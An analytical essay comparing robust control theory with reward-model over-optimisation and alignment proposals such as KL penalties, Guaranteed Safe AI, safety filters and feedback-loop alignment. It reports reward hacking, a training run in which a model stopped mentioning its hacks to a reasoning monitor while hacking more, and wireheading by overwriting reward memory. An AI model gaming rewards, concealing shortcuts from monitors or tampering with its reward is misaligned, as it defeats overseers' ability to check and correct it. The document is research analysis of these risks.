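A reward model learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, so it has the same gaps as those comparisons. Finding weaknesses in the Go program KataGo required a separate adversary, but ordinary training of the language model exposes the reward model's weaknesses.

Doyle's counterexample showed that minimising a cost function can produce a controller so sensitive that a 1 per cent error in the plant model destabilises the loop. Maximising a learned score similarly pushes a language model towards answers where errors in the score matter most. A small error seldom changes which of two answers scores higher, but the best-scoring of 60,000 answers will usually have a score that is too high, because overrated answers are more likely to rank first.

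The rest of the analogy is weaker. An LQG loop is linear, so an engineer can compute exactly where it becomes unstable. Training against a reward model has no such boundary, and true quality usually declines gradually while the score keeps rising. Researchers also have no agreed measure of distance between reward models. With a counterpart to the gap metric for plants, developers could tell whether a policy that does well on one reward function will do well on another. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance, EPIC, in 2020, and Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of them, STARC, in 2023, but neither has become a standard way to set tolerances for training language models. Developers usually report accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is weak evidence of accuracy on answers unlike those that people compared.

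In 2022, Skalse and colleagues called a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They showed that if training may reach any policy, such a proxy must, apart from trivial cases, rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The definition has no counterpart to a stability margin, which allows the plant to differ from its model. Any useful guarantee must therefore restrict how far training can move the policy.

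### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in answer quality when a language model is optimised too far against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

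They compared two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved by the relative entropy between the new policy and the starting one, which machine learning researchers call the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

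best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit made afterwards.

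Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so greater capability alone did not make over-optimisation start sooner. But Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

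Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers moving outside the range on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. This kind of error resembles unmodelled dynamics more than a wrong parameter value. Random error cannot explain the decline, because if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, and further optimisation always helps.

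One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the partly trained model's answers and refit the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that k such rounds would add βd ln k to the final score, if α and β stay the same from round to round. DAgger applies the same principle in imitation learning.

Direct alignment methods train the language model on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that answers again got worse beyond a certain KL divergence. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of a gold model, and the 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect.

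### How much optimisation the data can support

The curves of 2022 did not include a formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and developers have M comparisons, then its average true reward can rise by at most

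σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37 per cent.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The best gold score reached with each amount of data grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of labelled pairs. This relationship explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the score, and it held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score grows slowly with more data.

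The formula suggests how hard developers should optimise: the KL budget should grow roughly with ln(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Coarse-ID control similarly uses error bounds to adjust a design to the amount of data. But the labels in these experiments come from another model, as they did in 2022, so the results don't account for any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

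### Ensembles, pessimism and worst-case data

An engineer who distrusts a single plant model can design a controller that works for several. The machine learning counterpart is an ensemble of reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The developer scores an answer by the lowest score any model gives it, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tried both methods in a variant of the gold-model experiment. The methods practically eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling. They reduced it under reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty removed the rest.

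Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported a limit of reward model ensembles in the same year. Their ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pre-trained separately as well as fine-tuned separately. But sometimes every member scored the same kind of answer too highly, and optimisation exploited the shared error. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five members reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of members can bring it below 1. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the shared part either, because it is the same in every member's score. Randomised simulators have the same weakness when they all omit the same motor dynamics.

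Pessimistic methods directly account for the amount of evidence. Suppose answer A won 700 of 1,000 comparisons against a standard answer, and answer B won all three of its comparisons. A reward model fitted to the raw results would score B higher. But with 95 per cent confidence, A's true win rate is at least 68 per cent, while B's could be as low as 37 per cent, so a pessimistic method picks A. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the ordinary estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. Their guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the answers a good policy would give. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues applied pessimism to choosing among sampled answers, so that drawing more samples would not eventually make the choice worse.

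Distributionally robust methods instead assume that the mix of comparisons is wrong. In 2024 Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues trained language models with a focus on the group whose preferences the models fitted worst, increasing that group's weight during training. A year later Zaiyan Xu and colleagues let an adversary choose any distribution of preferences within a set distance of the data. Such training helps if future users differ from the people who supplied the comparisons, but it does little about a mistake common to every group, such as preferring an answer for its confident tone.

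These methods repeat the main moves of robust control, but the available citations are to other fields. Gao and colleagues call adversarial attacks on neural networks a closely related field and do not discuss robust control. Aouad and colleagues trace the worry about misspecified objectives to a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, then move straight to machine learning. Their review of ensembles and pessimism includes no work on robust control. Distributionally robust training takes its tools from optimisation and statistics. On this evidence, machine learning researchers rediscovered the principle that an optimum for a wrong model can be fragile, 44 years after Doyle's note. The evidence that they also rediscovered the individual remedies is weaker, because the researchers who developed them may have encountered the control literature through robust optimisation.

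### The penalty as an adversary

The commonest safeguard is older and simpler than any of these. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, so that training maximises

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the learned score, π is the policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual reason is that the reward model is more accurate on answers like those it was trained on.

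The same penalty can be derived from a game. For any function g that assigns a number to each answer, a standard inequality for relative entropy gives

E_π[g] ≤ τ·KL(π‖π₀) + τ ln E_π₀[exp(g/τ)]

with equality when g = τ ln(π/π₀). Rearranging it and adding the average score to both sides gives

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π₀) = min over g of { E_π[r − g] + τ ln E_π₀[exp(g/τ)] }

On the right, an adversary lowers the reward of each answer by g, and the last term penalises it for doing so. Maximising the penalised score therefore means planning for the worst change in reward after accounting for the adversary's penalty. This mirrors Hansen and Sargent's entropy penalty, where the adversary distorts probabilities instead of rewards.

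*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans et al., 2022) studies these worst-case changes. If τ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, the adversary lowers its reward by 0.23. If training has halved an answer's probability, the adversary raises its reward by 0.07. At the best policy, the altered rewards of all answers are equal, so changing the policy would not raise the average altered reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also derives a KL penalty from worst-case performance, but for disturbed inputs rather than wrong rewards.

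The penalty protects more against overrating rare answers than common ones. Suppose the starting model gives an answer with probability q, and the reward model overrates it by a points relative to all the others. The best policy multiplies the answer's odds by exp(a/τ), so it gives that answer more than half the time once a exceeds about τ ln(1/q). With τ = 0.1, that threshold is 0.46 points for a one-in-a-hundred answer and 2.1 points for a one-in-a-billion answer. The penalty implies an uncertainty set in which the tolerable error grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. This set follows from the choice of penalty, not from measured errors, so real reward models may not err in that pattern.

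The 2022 experiments give some reason for doubt. Varying the penalty changed where training stopped, but not the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be for the other.

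### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Equivalently, as q shrinks, the value reached with probability q eventually exceeds any multiple of ln(1/q). Heavy-tailed errors therefore eventually exceed the penalty's threshold, however large τ is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) takes its name from Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. It proves that if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any chosen score and any limit on KL divergence from the starting model, some policy has a higher average score and stays below the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's error and true quality has a light tail, such a policy can reach that score without being any better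 than the starting model.

Suppose the starting model's scores are all above 1, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and answers with huge scores are worthless glitches. The new policy gives an answer scoring above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the starting model. The last column shows the largest possible rise in the average score at the same KL divergence if the scores were Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

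| Threshold t | Share of glitches before | Share of glitches after | KL divergence | Rise in average score | Largest rise if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.06 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.007 |

The average score rises by 15 in every row while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. True quality falls slightly, because glitches have replaced a few good answers. A developer who saw a large gain in reward at almost no KL divergence would think the run was a great success.

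Penalising the χ² divergence instead would catch this policy. This divergence is the average of (π/π₀)² over the starting model's answers, minus 1. It is about 100,000 in the first row and 10 million in the second. The average of any score can rise by at most its standard deviation under the starting model times the square root of the χ² divergence, so keeping the divergence small limits the damage whenever the error has a finite variance. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan built a method that applies this divergence to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. But the penalty is also heavy for good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

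Kwa and colleagues did not find heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. A policy that used the best one in 1 per cent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 points, a very small gain for so much divergence. The search could not cover every string, and future rewards may be heavy-tailed. For instance, an agent that trades shares for profit has a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

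Light tails alone do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and true quality are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The result depends on independence, which they think real reward models violate. In their counterexample, true quality has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact except for middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an excellent one. However high a score the developer selects for, average quality never rises more than one standard deviation above its starting level.

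They suggest that such dependence explains the decline in the 2022 gold scores, since independent light-tailed errors would not produce it. They cite nothing from robust control, though control engineers would recognise the gap they exposed. The KL penalty guarantees a result only if the error distribution has an assumed shape, and few developers measure that shape.

### Training pressure on the wrong signal

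Over-optimisation can be seen as a special case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that does not do the task. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these often mention the shortcut, so monitors can look for it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety and security for the model. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on the written reasoning.

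Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run. But solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 per cent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

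In control terms, the reasoning was a sensor, and training on it made the sensor's reading part of the objective. The model could then score better by changing either its behaviour or the reading, and changing the reading was evidently easier. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The first run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages are not estimates for Gemini 4 Argon.

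Reward hacking may nonetheless be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given the Google run, how much weight this finding deserves depends on whether the evaluators detected cheating by checking the work itself or by reading what the models wrote about it.

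### Wireheading and robust decision processes

Wireheading is the extreme case, in which a system seizes the channel that delivers its reward, for example by overwriting the memory where the score is stored. The essay *The Hammer and the Nuke* connects it to robust Markov decision processes. It writes the reward that the system observes as R + ν, where R is the intended task reward and ν is the effect of tampering. A policy that must withstand an outside attacker solves

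max over π of min over ν of E[ Σ (R + ν) ]

while a system that can tamper with its own reward solves

max over π of max over ν in N(π) of E[ Σ (R + ν) ]

The minimum has become a maximum, and the set of possible changes, N(π), now depends on the policy, because the system's actions determine what it can tamper with.

The essay concludes that worst-case training does not prevent wireheading, since a policy that withstands harmful changes to its reward may still seek favourable ones. That is correct, and it also applies to the adversary behind the KL penalty. The essay proposes that a policy should instead be invariant, meaning that it takes the same actions whatever the state of the reward channel. Tampering would then not change the system's behaviour, so the system would supposedly have no reason to tamper. On this basis, the essay singles out certified methods such as Lipschitz bounds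 as progress towards alignment.

This step fails because a policy can be invariant and still wirehead. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for doing its task over ten steps, but can spend the first step overwriting its reward memory so that each later step scores 100. The policy "always overwrite first" never consults the memory, so it is invariant. It scores 900, against 10 for doing the task, and training on the observed reward would select it. Invariance restricts what a policy responds to, so it does not stop the policy from tampering with its reward. Nor is invariance necessary for safety, because a system that checks its reward sensor and reports faults is not invariant. The essay concedes that full invariance would rule out legitimate self-monitoring.

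The essay cites a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues that comes closer to what is needed. Their agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function, so a future in which the memory reads 100 gets no extra reward. This requires a reward function that the agent can apply to predicted outcomes, and a way to prevent training from rewarding the tampered reading.

The essay draws on robust reinforcement learning and the work of Brekelmans and colleagues, but not on robust control. It makes the sign change explicit, which helps show why defences against an attacker may not restrain the system itself. It also acknowledges that an agent that never tampers would still optimise R, which is only a proxy for what people want.

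## Proposals to bring control-style guarantees to alignment

Reward model researchers developed their remedies with little visible help from control engineering. Other alignment researchers have deliberately borrowed from control, hoping for the kind of assurance that allows an autopilot to enter service. A robust control engineer would judge any such assurance by its uncertainty set, asking which worlds it covers and whether anyone has checked that the real one is among them.

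### Early contacts

Control theory came up early on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. In *Without models*, Kennaway (2009) argued that a thermostat and a cruise control reach their goals without containing a model. Kennaway defined a model as signals inside the device that are related to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. A thermostat has only a rule, to switch the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule corresponds to nothing outside. Some readers replied that any device correlated with its surroundings contains a model in some sense, or that the thermostat works because of its designer's reasoning. Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model, but said that the designer does not have to put it into the device.

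LessWrong's *Control theory* entry similarly describes cruise control as holding a speed by measuring only that speed, with no information about the wind, the slope or the car's weight. This is true of simple feedback loops, but the designer still needs to know something about the plant. The bather in the shower needs no model of the pipes, yet the correction strength multiplied by the delay must stay below 1.57, so whoever chooses the strength needs at least an upper limit on the delay. The argument on the forum was about where the model is, not how wrong it can be before the loop fails.

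Kennaway also set exercises, and the answers to two of them anticipate later problems. In both, a control loop keeps its reading on target but fails to control what the reading stood for. A candle held near a thermostat makes the room colder while the thermostat's own temperature stays constant. Because of a British National Health Service target for how soon patients see a doctor, patients could not book more than four weeks ahead, so the figures met the target but people waited as long as before.

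*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. The part of control theory it uses most is reachability analysis, which computes where a system can get to from a given state and whether it can still return to safety. The paper suggests using this analysis to limit side effects, to act cautiously on unfamiliar inputs, and to give learned systems a checkable contract. It also describes letting a robot explore only where a trusted policy could still recover. For example, an aircraft could dive as long as it could pull out in time.

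Amodei and colleagues mention H-infinity control in only one clause, where they write that this kind of bounded exploration "seems related" to it. They also cite the formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system, an example of research on cyber-physical systems (computers that act on the physical world), but add that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

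Model error has a large place in the agenda, but the tools for handling it come from statistics and econometrics. Some econometric methods make assumptions about only some aspects of the data. Linear regression, for instance, can recover the right coefficients as long as the noise averages zero for every input, whatever its other properties. Robust control's uncertainty sets and stability margins would have been another obvious source of tools, but the agenda neglects them and cites the field only in passing. Control researchers did, however, later build a proposal on reachability analysis.

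### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. For an AI system that screens DNA orders, the specification would require it to reject sequences useful for making pathogens, and the world model would relate molecular structure to disease. The system can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

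Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because they think testing cannot give enough confidence. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. They accept that if a self-driving car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. That estimate is generous, since establishing that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

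"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. On the scale for world models, level 0 leaves the assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, level 3 is a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Tests with randomised simulators, the method behind most walking robots, are at level 3. Only levels 8 to 10, which put a definite limit on what the verifier has missed, give strong guarantees.

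The world model must also represent its own uncertainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is 99 per cent for 100 steps but 37 per cent for 10,000. A system that acts once a second for a day would need ε below about one in 8.6 million to keep the figure at 99 per cent.

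The formula is correct, but it is hard to see how anyone would obtain a value for ε. It treats model error as random and occasional, whereas the errors that worry control engineers are mostly permanent. A simulator that omits a motor's delay is wrong at every step of every run. ε also does not stay fixed when somebody searches for a policy that passes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,005 plans, of which five are safe, and the world model wrongly clears 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. Ten unsafe plans then pass along with the five safe ones, so two thirds of the approved plans are unsafe. The same thing happens when developers optimise against a reward model.

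The treatment of human behaviour is much closer to robust control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of people that is both accurate and readable. They propose instead to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. They call this nondeterminism, a term from automata theory, but control theorists would call the set an uncertainty set.

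The proposals also include checks during operation. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and a simpler backup system takes over if the two disagree. The backup is needed because some controllers, such as that of a moving car, can't safely be switched off. This can catch the permanent errors that ε describes badly, as long as they show up before the harm is done and the backup does not rely on the same mistaken model.

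One objection is that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model merely makes them explicit, which is fair. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing. Kennaway's thermostat holds a room's temperature without any model of the weather, because it corrects errors as they appear. A capable AI system might likewise succeed through feedback, or with a model that is accurate only along the path it takes, but a safety proof needs a model that is accurate about every harm the specification covers.

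At level 3, human experts would check the uncertainty set. At level 2, where the world model is a learned distribution over theories, developers would test whether it gives enough weight to theories that scientists have already proposed. Both methods are good for checking what the model contains but poor at finding what everybody left out. Bayesian averaging over theories, which Dalrymple and colleagues offer as the solution in principle to overconfident predictions, has the same limitation because it can only weigh the theories it includes.

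The approach is most convincing for systems that engineers design. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. In these cases, the world model describes a designed object, and the specification is short. The approach is least convincing for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on the user's whole situation.

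David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme builds on these ideas. The paper is also linked to control through Alessandro Abate, a contributor whose earlier work on provably safe digital controllers it cites. It takes mainly verification from control. Its set of human behaviours seems to have come from computer science, which would make it a rediscovery of the uncertainty set, though by people who were in a position to know the original.

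### Safety filters

Bajcsy and Fisac, who had both worked on safe robots in control, borrow the safety filter from that field in *Human-AI Safety* (2024). They start from the observation that an action can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable later. For example, a car approaching stopped traffic at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with b at 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves the car enough room to stop. The filter brakes if the driving program's next action would take the car out of this set, and otherwise doesn't intervene.

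To extend this to conversations, Bajcsy and Fisac replace position and speed with z, the AI system's internal state, such as a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. A function ℓ(z) is negative if the system's own assessment is that somebody may have come to harm. The value of a state is

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, of the smallest ℓ reached at any future time

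and the safe set contains every state for which V is at least zero. A program can compute V by working backwards. Each state's value is the smaller of its own ℓ and the value of the state that follows, when the AI system takes its best action and the person takes the worst one. This is a relative of the H-infinity game, scored by the closest approach to harm instead of a sum of costs.

A "predictive action bound" limits the imaginary person to actions they might take given the conversation. This bound is the scheme's uncertainty set. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food and may end up putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Whether a given first answer is safe depends on which actions the bound includes.

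| What the child might do | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each instruction, then wait for the next | Allowed, since a later message can still warn about metal | Allowed |
| Follow instructions, but start the microwave early | Blocked | Allowed |
| Anything at all | Blocked | Blocked |

The filter would fail with many real children under the most optimistic assumption, and it would block every conversation under the most cautious one, because no conversation would count as safe.

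Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that language models could supply the bound by generating the range of things a person might plausibly say or do. The models could also help define harm. In one anecdotal test, GPT-4 read a conversation about making popcorn and pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. This is a sensible use of what the models have learned about people, but if related models supply the bound, the definition of harm and the behaviour the filter is meant to check, one blind spot could affect all three, much as the members of a reward-model ensemble can share an error. Bajcsy and Fisac propose no independent check on the bound apart from statistical tests of the finished filter.

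Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the system starts in a state from which a fallback policy can keep it safe, the filter will keep it out of every state that it classifies as harmful. This holds whatever the ordinary policy proposes and whatever the person does within the bound. The guarantee covers only the states that the system classifies as harmful, and they note that a chatbot may fail to detect that it has hurt someone. It also requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will work.

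Their equation for computing V is too loose for this guarantee because it averages over what the AI system will observe next. Suppose an answer leads to a state with V = 1 nine times in ten and V = −1 otherwise. The average is 0.8, so a filter based on it could allow the answer, even though harm would become unavoidable one time in ten. To match the theorem, the calculation would have to use the worst plausible observation as well as the worst plausible person.

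Another drawback of interfering as little as possible, which Bajcsy and Fisac present as the ideal, is that the filter lets the system go right up to the edge of the safe set, where it has no margin for errors outside the bound. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, a car that starts braking at 75 metres hits the traffic at 17 metres per second. On a dry road, a half-second delay in the brakes uses up 15 metres, and the car hits the traffic at 13 metres per second. The designer can allow for both by enlarging the uncertainty set, but the car will then brake earlier than it usually needs to.

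Before Bajcsy and Fisac's 2024 proposal, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems, whose states are short lists of quantities such as position and speed. The proposal contains a theorem and a design for language models, but no experiment on a language model fitted with a filter. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out very rare disasters. The proposal clearly borrows from control, and it keeps the uncertainty set at the centre of the design.

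### Alignment as a feedback loop

A proof or a filter depends on a description of the system that may stop being true once the system changes itself. In February 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment during continual learning or self-improvement needs continual correction. Engineers sending a rocket to Mars measure and adjust its course during the flight, because small errors in its direction at launch grow over the journey. Developers would similarly measure an AI system's alignment after each round of self-improvement and correct any drift.

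In Millidge's proposal, the sensors are behavioural tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and methods for interpreting a network's internal states. The actuators are further training, edits to the network and changes to its activations while it runs. The set-point is a region of acceptable values, which somebody would have to define mathematically. Delay is the time between a change in the system and the response to it, and Millidge suggests removing it by pausing the system after every round.

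On this account, feedback is attractive mainly because it tolerates model error. Thermostats and other simple controllers manage complicated systems. A system held close to its target also behaves almost linearly, so standard LQR methods should apply. The designer must at least know which direction each actuator pushes the system, but does not need to fully understand self-improvement.

A small example shows how far this tolerance goes. Let e be the amount of misalignment, treated as a single number, and suppose that each round of self-improvement increases it by 20 per cent unless developers intervene:

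e(t+1) = 1.2·e(t) − k·e(t − d)

Here k is the strength of the correction and d is the measurement delay in rounds. The middle column of the table gives the values of k for which misalignment dies away. The last column gives the limit on the error that the best possible linear controller can tolerate, even if controllers that remember their earlier corrections are allowed. This limit is 1/1.2^(d+1). The error is the difference between a correction's actual and predicted effects, as a fraction of the predicted effect, and it can affect timing as well as strength.

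| Delay in rounds | Values of k that work | Limit on model error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 | 40% |
| 5 | None | 33% |
| 10 | None | 13% |

Millidge is right when there is no delay, because the strongest correction that works is eleven times the weakest, and a developer could find one in between with hardly any model. With a delay of four rounds, the ratio is only 1.3, and with five or more, no correction of this simple kind works. A controller that takes its earlier corrections into account can cope with longer delays, but it has to predict how misalignment grows, and the prediction must be more accurate the longer the delay. Faster growth also requires more accuracy. If misalignment doubled each round, a delay of two rounds would reduce the limit on model error to 12.5 per cent.

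Pausing removes the delay only for problems that tests can find during the pause. If a bad tendency appears only after months of use, or only once the system has a new ability, developers will measure it late however long they pause.

Another gap in the appeal to LQR is that its margins can vanish when the controller has only partial, noisy measurements, as in Doyle's counterexample. Behavioural tests provide measurements of this kind. Millidge replies in effect that developers can in theory observe nearly everything, because they can inspect every weight and activation, but concedes that full observability will probably require much better interpretability methods. If some kind of misalignment grows by itself and no sensor detects it, no controller can stabilise the loop. Good readings do not guarantee stability either, since in the Rohrs counterexample an adaptive controller could work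 well for a long time while its gain drifted towards instability.

Readers on a web forum objected mainly to the set-point. One wrote that the target for alignment is vague and that nobody can reliably detect how close a model is to it. If such a measurement existed, the reader added, developers could train the model to the target without control theory. That conclusion goes too far, because a system that keeps changing needs repeated correction, and the delays in the table would still matter. But the complaint about measurement is hard to answer. A controller brings the sensor's reading to the set-point, but the real quantity may not follow if the sensor is misled, as with the candle and the thermostat. An AI system can itself distort the reading, as the model in Google's training run did when it stopped mentioning its shortcuts but kept taking them.

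Another reader doubted that self-improvement would be smooth enough for such methods, because small changes to a system could greatly change its behaviour. A third described, but did not endorse, the pessimists' argument that a misaligned system would accept correction while it was weak and resist it later. A rocket does not resist correction, and its engineers know its laws of motion. An uncertainty set for self-improvement would have to specify how much misalignment one round can add, how late the sensors are and how reliably the actuators work. Millidge recognises this need and calls for experiments on weaker systems and toy models to learn roughly what these dynamics look like, but nobody has yet measured such a set.

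### Optimal control without the margins

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware to society, and asks researchers to state at which layer they measure and intervene. This would make it easier to see how one safeguard interferes with another. A worked example then joins two of the layers:

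w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + noise

Here w is the list of a network's weights, u is the update applied in training, and y is a single score for the network's behaviour, such as toxicity. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and an LQR rule chooses the update. Perrier appeals to the separation principle, the theorem that an engineer can design these two parts separately and still minimise expected cost.

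This is LQG control, the design that Doyle's counterexample applies to, and the example does not check its margins. A more basic problem is that the example relies on a steady filter that does not exist in the realistic case. In a network with two weights and c = (1, 1), the score depends on the sum of the weights and contains no information about their difference. Noise shifts the difference at every step, no measurement corrects the estimate of it, and the error grows without limit. The equation for the filter's steady state has a solution only if the noise pushes the weights along a single direction, which is implausible when training a large network.

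Elsewhere in the paper, Perrier recommends H-infinity control for unmodelled dynamics and rightly says that a guarantee about outputs must allow for errors in the estimated weights, but the example includes neither point. The example's uncertainty is Gaussian noise of known size around a linear model that Perrier calls a toy and that nobody has compared with a real training run. Forty-seven years after Doyle's note, a proposal to bring control theory into alignment could still adopt optimal control without guaranteeing stability margins.

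### Cheaper proofs and unchecked models

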